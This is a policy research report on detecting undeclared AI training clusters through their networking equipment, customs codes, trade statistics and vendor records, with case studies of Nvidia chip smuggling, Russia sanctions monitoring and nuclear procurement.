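Bitmain's Antminer S21, a common mining machine, draws about 3.5 kilowatts and has a single copper Ethernet port that runs at 10 or 100 megabits per second. A 100-megawatt mine could power about 28,000 of them. They would need some 600 ordinary 48-port switches, and probably a fibre link from each switch or building to a central point. At one kilobit per second per machine, the whole mine would need an internet connection of about 28 megabits per second, less than many homes have. An on-site server that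 relays messages for groups of machines could reduce this further. Remote monitoring and software updates add some traffic, but none of it requires 400-gigabit-per-second ports.

The network would distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from a training cluster even if both used GPUs. Ethereum miners ran large numbers of graphics cards, the same general type of chip that AI developers use, until Ethereum stopped relying on mining in September 2022. An owner could therefore try to explain a building full of GPUs as a mine for some other currency. But Ethereum miners usually attached each card to a cheap computer through a single data lane, where a gaming PC or a server would provide 16. Each card kept the data it needed in its own memory and worked alone, so a faster connection would not have earned the miner more. Miners linked the computers with ordinary Ethernet.

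### Smelters, steelworks and electrolysis plants

A factory's network carries measurements and commands. In an aluminium smelter, a current passes through a long row of tanks, called pots, and separates the metal from its ore. A modern pot runs at around 300,000 amperes and 4.2 volts, or about 1.3 megawatts, so 100 megawatts supplies roughly 80 pots. Each pot has a controller that tracks the voltage, adjusts the position of the electrodes and adds ore. These tasks take a few readings per second.

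Steelworks and electrolysis plants, which split water to make hydrogen, have similar control systems. A single electric arc furnace can draw 100 megawatts. The commands that coordinate a rolling mill's many motors must arrive on time, but they are short. The older industrial standard PROFIBUS runs at up to 12 megabits per second, and its Ethernet-based successor PROFINET usually runs at 100 megabits per second. Cameras and office computers add traffic, so a factory may have a backbone of 1 or 10 gigabits per second.

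Factories use optical fibre too, often because electrical interference near furnaces and smelting pots can disturb signals in copper. Fibre at a site claimed to be a smelter is therefore unremarkable unless there are tens of thousands of cables or the modules at the cable ends run at 400 gigabits per second.

### The three sites compared

The table scales each site to 100 megawatts. The low figures for the cluster assume 67,000 H100s with one port each, copper cables in the racks, a top layer with one-seventh of full capacity, 128-port switches and modules that serve two cables. The high figures scale down Meta's site, with two ports per accelerator, and assume full capacity in all three layers. The figures for the mine and the smelter are rough estimates based on typical equipment.

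| Per 100 MW | Training cluster | Bitcoin mine | Aluminium smelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main machines | 55,000–67,000 accelerators | About 28,000 mining machines | About 80 pots |
| Ports of 400 Gb/s or more on those machines | 67,000–110,000 | None | None |
| Transceivers of 400 Gb/s or more | 80,000–390,000 | None | None |
| Slower transceivers | Thousands, for management and other networks | Up to about 1,200 | Up to a few hundred |
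| Switches | 1,700–4,400, very fast | About 600, ordinary | Tens to a few hundred, mostly industrial |
| Fibre cables | 80,000–330,000 | Up to about 600 | Up to a few hundred |

The estimates for the mine and the smelter could be several times too high or too low without changing the result, because neither site needs any of the fastest networking equipment. Even a cluster with only half a transceiver per accelerator, like DeepSeek's, would need more than 30,000 transceivers at this scale.

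The total number of network ports is less useful for telling a cluster from a mine, since a mine can have tens of thousands. Clusters also have a slow network that looks much like a mine's and monitors temperatures, fans and power supplies. NVIDIA's parts list for 4,608 accelerators includes 69 small switches and 3,290 ordinary copper network connectors for this monitoring.

A cluster that occupied only part of a real mine would be harder to recognise. Five megawatts would power about 3,300 H100s, which would need around 8,000 transceivers on a two-layer network like NVIDIA's. That would still be far more than the rest of the mine would need, but it would be a small order by industry standards. The site's total power use would also look normal.

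Fast switches and transceivers in these quantities would contradict the claim that a site is only a bitcoin mine, a GPU mine, a smelter, a steelworks or an electrolysis plant, but would be consistent with a commercial cloud or a mine whose owner also rents out AI servers. They also would not reveal that a cloud operator had understated its accelerators by a third, because the amount of networking equipment per accelerator varies by much more than that among lawful designs.

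The equipment also shows only what a site could do. Meta planned its cluster for either training or inference (running finished models). The developers of the Beam model used the same type of rack and network between racks for training and for their main inference work. In the reinforcement-learning stage, they assigned about four to five times as many accelerators to inference as to training. An inventory of the site at that stage would have shown a large cluster capable of training, even though most of its accelerators were generating text.

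## How imports, customs records and vendor data could reveal a cluster

The owner of a disguised cluster has to order networking equipment, pay for it and bring it to the site, even if the finished network is hidden inside a building. Manufacturers, banks, freight companies and customs offices record these steps for their own purposes. A verifier could use their records to estimate how many accelerators a country's networks could serve, and compare that with the number the country declares.

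### What verification researchers propose

Wasil and colleagues would combine their search of customs data for unexplained shipments with financial intelligence. Banks would flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, and governments would compare the payments with customs records. The network of a 100-megawatt cluster costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Payments of that size would be hard to hide, although a buyer could divide them among shell companies.

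Two ways to evade customs analysis are to make chips locally and to use older chips, but a cluster built either way still needs a network. A buyer who assembled a cluster from old accelerators would not appear in records of new chip imports, but might still have to import switches and transceivers.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest collecting public statements and privately disclosed documents from data centre suppliers, because data centres have many specialised components besides AI chips. They expect less of this method than of their six main approaches, which include whistleblower programmes and monitoring devices attached to chips. They class it as supplementary, meaning that its scope is very limited or that a determined state could clearly get around it.

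They also point out that trying to hide a data centre can expose it. A state that built one underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and someone there could report it. Similarly, a buyer who orders networking equipment through several intermediaries makes the paper trail harder to follow but increases the number of people who know about the order.

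### The customs codes for network equipment

Customs offices classify traded goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes. More than 190 administrations use it, and it covers over 98 percent of goods in world trade, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Countries can add digits to make finer distinctions.

Switches and optical transceivers usually come under customs code 8517.62, which covers machines that receive, convert and transmit voice, images or other data. FreightAmigo's *HS Code for Optical Communication Equipment* lists optical fibre cable separately, under 8544.70, but that code also includes cable for telephone and home broadband networks.

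None of the American, British or Chinese customs codes examined here separates an 800-gigabit module from office equipment. The 2026 tariff schedule from the US International Trade Commission (USITC) divides subheading 8517.62 into three lines: modems, switching and routing apparatus, and everything else. Quantities are recorded as a number of units, with no breakdown by speed.

Rulings by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) indicate how broad these lines are. CBP's *The tariff classification of an ethernet switch from China* (2025) puts a switch from Verifone, a maker of payment terminals, in the line for switching and routing apparatus. The largest switches in an AI cluster would go in the same line. CBP's *The tariff classification of optical transceivers from China* (2018) assigned one code to a 10-gigabit Ethernet module and a 100-gigabit InfiniBand module. That line no longer exists,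 but later that year CBP's *The tariff classification of small form-factor pluggable transceivers from China* (2018) put a one-gigabit Cisco module in the "everything else" line, which still exists. CBP's *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 3901-24-131277* (2024) puts even copper cables with transceiver-style plugs under 8517.62. In Britain, HMRC's *Information for ruling 600008976* (2023) uses the same code for a device that switches wavelengths in telecom networks.

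China's customs code 85177950 covers only laser transceiver modules, so Chinese statistics separate modules from switches, but they don't separate fast modules from slow ones.

The next edition of the Harmonized System, which takes effect on 1 January 2028, will probably not make network equipment easier to identify in customs records. The World Customs Organization's summary, *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, reports 428 new subheadings and highlights vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste. The European Commission mentions changes for semiconductors and transducers but not network equipment, and Thomson Reuters' *WCO 2028 amendment* (2026) does not include heading 85.17, which covers network equipment, among the changed headings. These summaries do not list every new subheading, so a change within 85.17 is still possible.

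Governments can already propose codes for the edition of the Harmonized System after that, normally due five years later. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) invites proposals to describe new products or technologies, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *ITC Seeks Input on Future Changes to Harmonized System* gives 1 October 2027 as the suggested deadline.

Creating a new national line would be much quicker. USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* created separate American lines for organic and other Brussels sprouts from July 2026, so a line for transceivers of 400 gigabits per second or more should not be too specific. Nobody seems to have requested one, as USITC's *Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026) lists no requests for 8517.62. An international agreement could require all its members to create the same line.

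### National trade statistics

Most governments publish monthly trade totals for each tariff code and partner country. These totals are the easiest records to obtain, but they leave out buyers' names and combine fast and slow equipment.

Customs records can be harder to use when they give the weight of modules rather than the number. China records module exports by weight, and the figure for October 2025 was 287,762 kilograms, according to the Chinese rating agency Dagong Global (2025). A small office module weighs very roughly 20 grams and an 800-gigabit one perhaps 100 grams, so the total could represent about 14 million office modules, about three million 800-gigabit modules, or a mixture.

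The average price helps narrow this down, because fast modules cost more. Dagong Global puts China's monthly module exports at a little over $400 million and 280,000 kilograms, or about $1,400 per kilogram. At 100 grams each, the modules would cost $140 on average. That is less than the previous section's lowest estimate for a 400-gigabit module, so the exports must include many cheaper, slower products. If a country with no large declared data centre suddenly began to import modules at several times that price per kilogram, an investigator would have reason to look further.

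Prices also change for other reasons. The Star's *From optical modules to chips* (2026) reports that the value of China's fibre and cable exports rose by 263.8 percent in the year to March 2026, while the average price rose by 204.3 percent. These figures imply that the quantity grew by only about 20 percent. An investigator who looked only at the value would have greatly overestimated the growth in cabling.

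Financial analysts already use such data to follow individual companies. Citi's *China Optical Transceiver* (2024) predicted a strong quarter for Eoptolink, a large transceiver maker in the Chinese province of Sichuan, from the province's exports, which had risen 182 percent in a year to 1.1 billion yuan. The method works because a few manufacturers account for much of a province's exports. It reveals more about the seller than the buyer, and it misses factories abroad. Dagong Global reports that another Chinese manufacturer, Huagong Tech, can make 150,000 to 200,000 modules a month in Thailand, each rated at 800 gigabits or more, and those would appear in Thai statistics.

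### Mirror statistics

A government that wanted to hide a cluster could publish false import figures, but it could not change its trading partners' export figures. Mirror statistics compare a country's reported imports with the exports its partners report sending there. If one country reports selling $100 million of modules to another that reports buying only $20 million, the difference needs an explanation.

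Import and export records often differ for innocent reasons. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, while exporters leave them out. Goods may leave in December and arrive in January, or pass through a third country that one side records as the destination.

Transceivers have a further problem, because the two sides may use different codes. China's code for modules falls under 8517.79, "Parts", according to the tariff database Treayo, while American rulings place modules under 8517.62. An honestly declared shipment would then appear as parts in China's export data and as machines in American import data, leaving an apparent gap under both six-digit codes. An investigator would have to combine both codes on both sides and compare by value, since China records kilograms and the United States records units. The combined total would include much unrelated telecom equipment,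 so a gap would have to be large to stand out, and it would be most convincing if it persisted for many months.

### Shipment records and export licences

Records of individual shipments can show which companies were involved. A bill of lading, which a carrier issues for a consignment, lists the sender, the receiver, a short description of the goods and their weight. Customs declarations and the attached invoices are more detailed and often include the part number.

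Part numbers can reveal the speed and type of link, which the customs code leaves out. CBP's *The country of origin of Octal Small Form Factor Pluggable transceiver modules* (2026) concerns only where the goods come from, but it lists models such as "800G OSFPDR8", from which anybody in the industry could tell both. The Federal Communications Commission is drafting an import ban on Chinese transceivers, according to Economic View's *US weighs import ban on Chinese optical modules* (2026). If the ban goes ahead, such detail may become more common in American import records, because importers would probably have to document the origin of each model.

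Commercial data firms sell some shipment records. TradeInt's *China Export Data for Network Switches and Routers Under HS Code 851762* lists companies that have exported goods under this code. One of them is Hikvision, best known for surveillance cameras, so analysts would need to filter the list. The United States makes manifests public for sea freight but not for air freight, so the records may miss transceivers, which are light and expensive enough to send by air. The named receiver may also be a distributor or freight company with no connection to the final site.

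An export licence can link a shipment to its end user and intended use, because the applicant usually has to identify both. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme for commercial arms sales, as a precedent. Officials check some transactions before granting the licence, some between licensing and shipment, and some after delivery. A check after delivery could establish, for example, that 50,000 transceivers are in the declared data centre.

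Such records exist only for goods that need a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on civilian goods with military uses, lists equipment specially designed to combine computers over external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. But it exempts network cards and passive parts, and it doesn't cover general-purpose Ethernet equipment, which is not specially designed for that task. Governments would have to extend licensing to fast switches and transceivers before they could rely on these records.

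### Vendor sales, serial numbers and support

Equipment makers know exactly which models they sell and in what quantities, and there are few of them at the top of the market. The Star ranks Zhongji InnoLight first and Eoptolink second, and puts InnoLight's share of 1.6-terabit module sales in 2025 at as much as 70 percent. A verifier with access to a few companies' order books could therefore account for most of the fastest modules.

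Public company reports are much less detailed. The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026) cites InnoLight's annual report for the figure that sales outside China made up 90 percent of its 2025 revenue, and lists Google, Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba among its customers. Such a report might reveal a sudden shift in sales towards one region, but it would not show which building the transceivers went to. Some customers, such as Nvidia, also resell transceivers with their own systems.

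A verifier could use serial numbers to track individual transceiver modules. Each module contains a small memory chip, readable by the switch, that normally stores its manufacturer, model and serial number, so the operator of a declared site can use software to list every installed module without unplugging any. If manufacturers gave the verifier the serial numbers of all modules shipped to a country, the verifier could cross off those at declared sites and ask what happened to the rest.

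This resembles the chain of custody that Baker and colleagues propose for AI chips, supported by inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. The data in a transceiver's memory is easier to fake. Sellers of compatible modules already program it so that their products work in another brand's switches. An inspector would therefore have to open some units and compare them with factory records.

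Warranty and support records can show where equipment went after the first sale. A customer who returns a faulty module gives an address, and one who asks for help with a congested network may describe its size and layout. Vendors may also learn about a site when its switches download software or renew a licence. The owner of a hidden cluster could avoid this contact with vendors, but OpenAI's experience with a single unreliable transceiver suggests that faulty parts need quick attention. Without vendor support, the owner would need more skilled staff and would have to buy more spares in advance.

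### Who could obtain the records

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | Access for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| National statistics | Monthly value and quantity by code and country | Customs and statistics offices | Mostly public |
| Mirror statistics | Differences between two countries' totals | Anyone who compares the published figures | Mostly public |
| Bills of lading | Sender, receiver and description of one consignment | Carriers, customs offices, data firms | Partly for sale, often not for air freight |
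| Customs declarations | Part numbers, quantities and importer | Customs offices | Needs that government's cooperation |
| Export licences | Declared end user and use | The exporting government | Needs its cooperation, and covers only controlled goods |
| Sales and serial numbers | Exact models, individual units and first buyer | Manufacturers and distributors | Needs their consent or a legal order |
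| Warranty and support data | Later location and condition of equipment | Vendors and resellers | Needs their consent or a legal order |
| Payments | Buyer, seller and amount | Banks | Through national financial authorities |

Records that anyone can get are the least specific. For more specific records, a verifier depends mainly on the countries that export the equipment, since a state hiding a cluster has little reason to hand over honest customs files. An agreement could require exporting members to share customs declarations and sales data with an inspectorate, which would have to protect trade secrets such as prices and customer lists.

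Some governments have more access to vendor data than others because of where the manufacturers are located. China could require InnoLight and Eoptolink to disclose what they ship to American customers. The United States cannot require Chinese companies to disclose the modules they sell within China, and those modules never pass through customs.

### A hypothetical reconciliation

Suppose a country imports 150,000 fast transceivers and declares 20,000 accelerators. It makes no transceivers itself and exports none. All the numbers in this example are invented. If M is the number of modules, r the number of transceivers per accelerator and D the number of declared accelerators, then

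undeclared accelerators = M/r − D.

The imported modules would serve 30,000 accelerators at five modules each, or 60,000 at 2.5 each. Subtracting the 20,000 declared accelerators leaves 10,000 to 40,000 unaccounted for.

This range is too narrow. Most of the designs in the previous section use between 1.5 and six transceivers per accelerator, which would put the number of undeclared accelerators anywhere from 5,000 to 80,000. Even with the original ratios, the calculation assumes that every module is at work in a back-end network. The country might reasonably give this account of its imports:

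- 15,000 modules are spares or have replaced faulty ones.
- 30,000 are in storage for a data centre still under construction.
- 21,000 connect storage systems and front-end networks.

That leaves 84,000 modules, enough for about 17,000 to 34,000 accelerators. This is between about 3,000 fewer and 14,000 more than the country declared, so there may be no hidden cluster. The estimate can also be too low. If the country already had 30,000 modules before the records began, and none of the deductions apply, the upper limit rises from 40,000 undeclared accelerators to 52,000. Replacements add to the uncertainty every year, because import totals still count modules that have been scrapped.

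A verifier could get a better estimate by counting modules at the declared sites. If inspectors find four modules for each of the 20,000 declared accelerators, including those for storage and front-end networks, that accounts for 80,000. The uncertain ratio of modules to accelerators then applies only to the other 70,000, which would serve 14,000 to 28,000 accelerators. If inspectors also find 45,000 modules in warehouses and scrap bins, the remaining 25,000 would serve 5,000 to 10,000 accelerators. The range no longer includes zero because the deductions are now counted instead of estimated.

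The remaining 25,000 modules would justify questions and perhaps an inspection, but not an accusation, since an ordinary cloud company might have bought them.

The method works best in countries that import few modules. Eoptolink alone made 7.1 million modules of all speeds in the first half of 2025, according to Dagong Global, so the 150,000 in the example are about 2 percent of one company's half-year output. If a country imported six million fast modules and the records were off by 5 percent, the error would be 300,000 modules, enough for 60,000 to 120,000 accelerators. An error that large could hide a cluster the size of the imagined 130-megawatt bitcoin mine.

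### When a second count helps

A count of network equipment is less precise than a good count of chips. Its value depends on whether the two counts fail for different reasons.

A chip count may miss accelerators that were smuggled in, bought before registration began, or left out of an operator's report. The switches and transceivers may have come from different manufacturers and distributors, and at a different time, in which case whoever hid the chips would have to hide those purchases too. Suppose a chip count and a count of networking equipment each have a 30 percent chance of missing a given cluster. The chance that both miss it is 9 percent if the causes are unrelated, but 30 percent if the same trick defeats both.

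Equipment that arrives already assembled is close to the second case. Nvidia's GB300 rack, which includes accelerators, network cards and scale-up switches, may appear in customs records as one machine with one code and one description. False paperwork would then hide the chips and everything installed with them, so counting scale-up switches in those records would add no information.

The scale-out network usually offers another chance to detect a cluster, because different companies may ship the switches, transceivers and fibre between the racks separately. That chance shrinks when one supplier delivers a complete cluster on a single invoice, or when one false end-user statement covers the whole order. Co-packaged optics reduce it further, because they leave fewer separate modules to count.

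## What trade records have caught and missed so far

Nobody has yet used trade records to enforce a limit on AI training, but investigators have spent several years tracking violations of a related rule. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time it refused licences by default. Smugglers have moved chips through front companies and third countries, and researchers, journalists and prosecutors have tried to trace the chips. Their results are a fair test of how well commercial records reveal hidden hardware, although the cases almost always involve chips and servers rather than network equipment.

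### Chips named in public documents

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. In the trade data, it identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is little more than the price of one eight-accelerator server.

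In 2024, for a New York Times investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan, with paperwork that mentioned restricted Nvidia chips. Other records listed the same company as sending similar hardware to a buyer in Beijing. Neither shipment alone would have attracted much attention. The search worked because the paperwork described the goods accurately and the company used the same name for both shipments. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), another investigative group, similarly used export data to find six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies.

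For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS also read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. Many of the chips were single line items in large orders from regional resellers. One state institute ordered four A100s as part of a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but it had not yet awarded the contract. Such documents show what a buyer intended to get, but the goods may never arrive.

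The two searches together found about 500 chips, far fewer than the 100,000 that the hypothetical 130-megawatt bitcoin mine would hold. About 440 of the 500 are an estimate for the 50 shipments, based on the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid. C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it read only about six months of procurement records and counted only chips that the documents named.

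### How much the open records missed

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the AI computing power in the country. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. The first starts with a list of alleged diversions totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers who sell banned chips inside China by the number of chips each sells a year. Most of the evidence for both numbers comes from journalists'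 interviews with dealers, and the ranges are very wide, at 20 to 200 dealers in 2025, each usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of about 700,000.

The chips that C4ADS found in open records were less than 0.1 percent of the total if Epoch AI's median estimate is right, and about 0.2 percent if its lowest is. The comparison is partly unfair to C4ADS, because Epoch AI tried to include chips nobody had seen, while C4ADS counted only what it could document. But the list of alleged diversions, which contains no guesses about undetected smuggling, also totals about 300 times C4ADS's count.

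Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power on that list. One is a prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns the cloud company Megaspeed. Open records failed to reveal most of the alleged smuggling by volume, but journalists did find Megaspeed's imports in customs records.

Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25 percent of the diverted computing power, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This estimate is uncertain: Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, and a note gives 10 to 60 percent. A government that used customs data to find hidden clusters would also have no direct way to count the ones it missed.

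### Megaspeed's imports and its installed chips

Country totals raised suspicions about Southeast Asia but could not resolve them. Malaysia imported about $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. A boom in either lawful data centres or smuggling would produce such a figure. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore investigated servers sent to Malaysia by companies in Singapore, but its minister K. Shanmugam said investigators did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

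Shipment records gave a much clearer picture of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and rents AI servers in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers such as Alibaba. Bloomberg added up customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia and found that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation (Thairath Online, *Who is Megaspeed?*, 2025). C4ADS took its $4.6 billion figure for Megaspeed from this press reporting. Its own contribution was to study who ultimately owns the company.

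The New York Times used ImportGenius, a commercial database of shipment records, to trace nearly $2 billion of chip purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Its article *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. The records showed the buyer, the seller and the amount because Megaspeed and its suppliers brought the chips into Malaysia openly and under their real names.

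The subtraction described in the previous section can also be applied to chips instead of transceivers. Nvidia audited Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request and found servers and racks containing about 86,000 chips. That left a gap of 50,000 chips, enough for a very large cluster.

A gap between imports and installations has several possible causes, and the public evidence does not show which applies. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but that it has not said how many it found in the warehouses. Chips in storage could realistically explain at least part of the gap. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton describes a Malaysian data centre where American officials found restricted chips still in their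 boxes. However, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion (quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026), which is not a finding that diversion took place. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is also still investigating. Almost a year after Bloomberg published its import total, nobody has shown publicly where all 136,000 chips are.

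It is also unclear how far trade data prompted the official investigation. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) write that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" revealed suspicious activity, but they do not describe the monitoring. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June. Officials already suspected the company when the press published its customs findings months later.

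Megaspeed's case shows that customs records can correct a vendor's account. Nvidia says that it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian records list at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arriving for the company that November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia had also given American officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low. Transceiver and switch makers also sell through intermediaries, so their order books could be incomplete in the same way.

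### Supermicro and the buyer who could not use the servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, in what Fortune (2026) describes as one of the highest-profile smuggling prosecutions so far. Prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. The indictment specifically alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that most of the diverted servers went there. Because the allegations are unproven, Epoch AI assumes that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

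The paperwork for such a sale can look normal, since the buyer exists and has a plausible business. One of the prosecutors' arguments in the indictment is that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was ordering. Grunewald similarly calculates that the servers reportedly received by OBON, a Bangkok company, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

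Network purchases could provide a second check of this type. By the earlier estimates for a 100-megawatt site, a company that intended to run these servers as a training cluster would need roughly 80,000 to 390,000 fast transceivers and at least 1,700 switches. If it ordered the servers without a matching network, that would suggest somebody else was going to use them, although a landlord might supply the network or the server maker might include it in the price. The check would also show only that the servers were probably leaving Thailand, not where they went. None of the published accounts of the case mentions such a check.

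The government seems to have noticed the trade well before the public could. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department decided to hold shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment. Officials have customs declarations, licence applications and legal powers to demand documents, and they were still using those powers in December 2026. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness in several investigations. Estimates of how much open records miss therefore understate what an inspectorate with full access could find.

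Even full access to trade records would leave gaps. The Wire China reports that a Texas businessman used a shell company in Houston to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo. Because this first sale took place inside the United States, it created no import record in Southeast Asia for analysts to find. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company and shipped 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Other smugglers misdeclared their goods or removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware. Searching customs records by product name will miss mislabelled servers, and a single inspection can't show whether the chips stay in place afterwards.

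### The absence of cases involving network equipment

No publicly known investigation has found a hidden AI cluster through switches, network cards or transceivers. C4ADS, All Eyes on Wagner and the newspapers began their searches with the names of chips, servers or companies, and the prosecutions concern chips or servers.

The closest example is a contract in C4ADS's procurement data. Peking University Health Science Centre ordered a Quantum-2 QM9700, an Nvidia InfiniBand switch with 64 ports of 400 gigabits per second, together with a Dell storage system and a Huawei server. C4ADS flagged the contract because the switch is subject to American export controls. The contract's entry lists no Nvidia accelerator, so a search only for restricted chips could have missed it.

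This partly supports the idea that network equipment can reveal AI hardware when chips do not, but the case is small and easy. One such switch connects at most 64 accelerators at full speed. The university also published the contract under its own name and stated its purpose, a medical AI platform, neither of which someone hiding a cluster would do.

Hardly anyone has tried this method, so the lack of successes does not show that it fails. Export controls mainly target chips, which also account for most of a cluster's cost, so prosecutors and journalists have good reason to look for chips first. Megaspeed's imports would have been a natural place to try the method, but a count of transceivers could not have shown whether 50,000 chips were missing unless investigators also knew how Megaspeed had designed its networks. At the usual ratios, 136,000 accelerators would need about 200,000 to 820,000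 transceivers, and 86,000 would need about 130,000 to 520,000, so the two ranges largely overlap.

### Networking goods and the sanctions on Russia

Governments have experience monitoring trade in networking equipment as part of their sanctions on Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up a common list of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The list now has 50 six-digit customs codes in several tiers. Code 8517.62, which covers switches and most transceivers, is in the second tier, for electronics that Russia may be able to make but prefers to buy from the countries imposing sanctions. Exporters and banks are supposed to examine sales under these codes with particular care.

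Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so analysts relied on its trading partners' statistics and on commercially sold shipment records. Imports of the listed goods fell sharply after the invasion of Ukraine, then recovered as traders found new routes, especially through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported nearly $9 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the sanctions.

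Mirror statistics exposed part of the rerouting. European exports of sanctioned goods to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia jumped in 2022, far above previous levels. The Financial Times compared the two sides' figures in 2023 and reported that only about half of some $2 billion in controlled European goods appeared to have reached the three countries. The rest left the European Union according to export records but never arrived at the stated destination, most likely because the trucks had gone to Russia.

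This evidence is a limited test of network monitoring. The totals combine many kinds of goods, and none isolates code 8517.62, which is itself broad. They showed that goods were reaching Russia, and roughly how, but not which factory or building received them.

One encouraging point in the Russian case is that Russia's silence did not hide the change in its imports. But the importers could succeed without hiding it. Detection was useful only where another government was willing to act on it, and the trade in listed goods continued for years while analysts measured it.

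Records of individual shipments again revealed more than trade totals. Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* reports that Bloomberg analysed trade data and found that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company had sold Russian buyers more than 1,000 Dell servers containing Nvidia H100s between April and August 2024. If each server held eight H100s, the sales involved more than 8,000 chips, many times the number in C4ADS's 50 shipments. India does not enforce the American sanctions, so the seller had little reason to disguise the goods. As with Megaspeed, the records worked best for shipments that the company could declare openly.

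Most fast Ethernet switches and transceivers need no special licence today, so importers usually describe them honestly. If an agreement on AI training made large purchases suspicious, the owner of a hidden cluster would have a motive to use false descriptions and intermediaries, and trade records might become less reliable just when governments began to depend on them. Equipment imported before the agreement would be easier to trace.

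### Two orders for aluminium tubes

Intelligence agencies have a longer record of using purchases to infer secret nuclear facilities. Two cases from the early 2000s involved almost the same product, high-strength aluminium tubes, which can be parts of a gas centrifuge. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use, and a plant needs thousands of centrifuges. The same alloys also have ordinary industrial and military uses.

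In April 2003, at Germany's request, authorities stopped a French freighter in Egypt carrying 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes. A German trader had told export officials that the tubes were for a Chinese aircraft manufacturer, but investigators concluded that the real customer was North Korea. The tubes had the dimensions of the outer casing of a European centrifuge design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had copied. Khan had passed the technology to other countries, and his dealings with North Korea gave investigators a separate reason to suspect an enrichment programme there.

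The purchase did not show where the centrifuges were or how many North Korea had built, and in 2007 American officials said they had become less confident that a production-scale programme existed. In 2010, seven years after the procurement evidence had pointed to a real programme, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that his hosts said held 2,000 working centrifuges.

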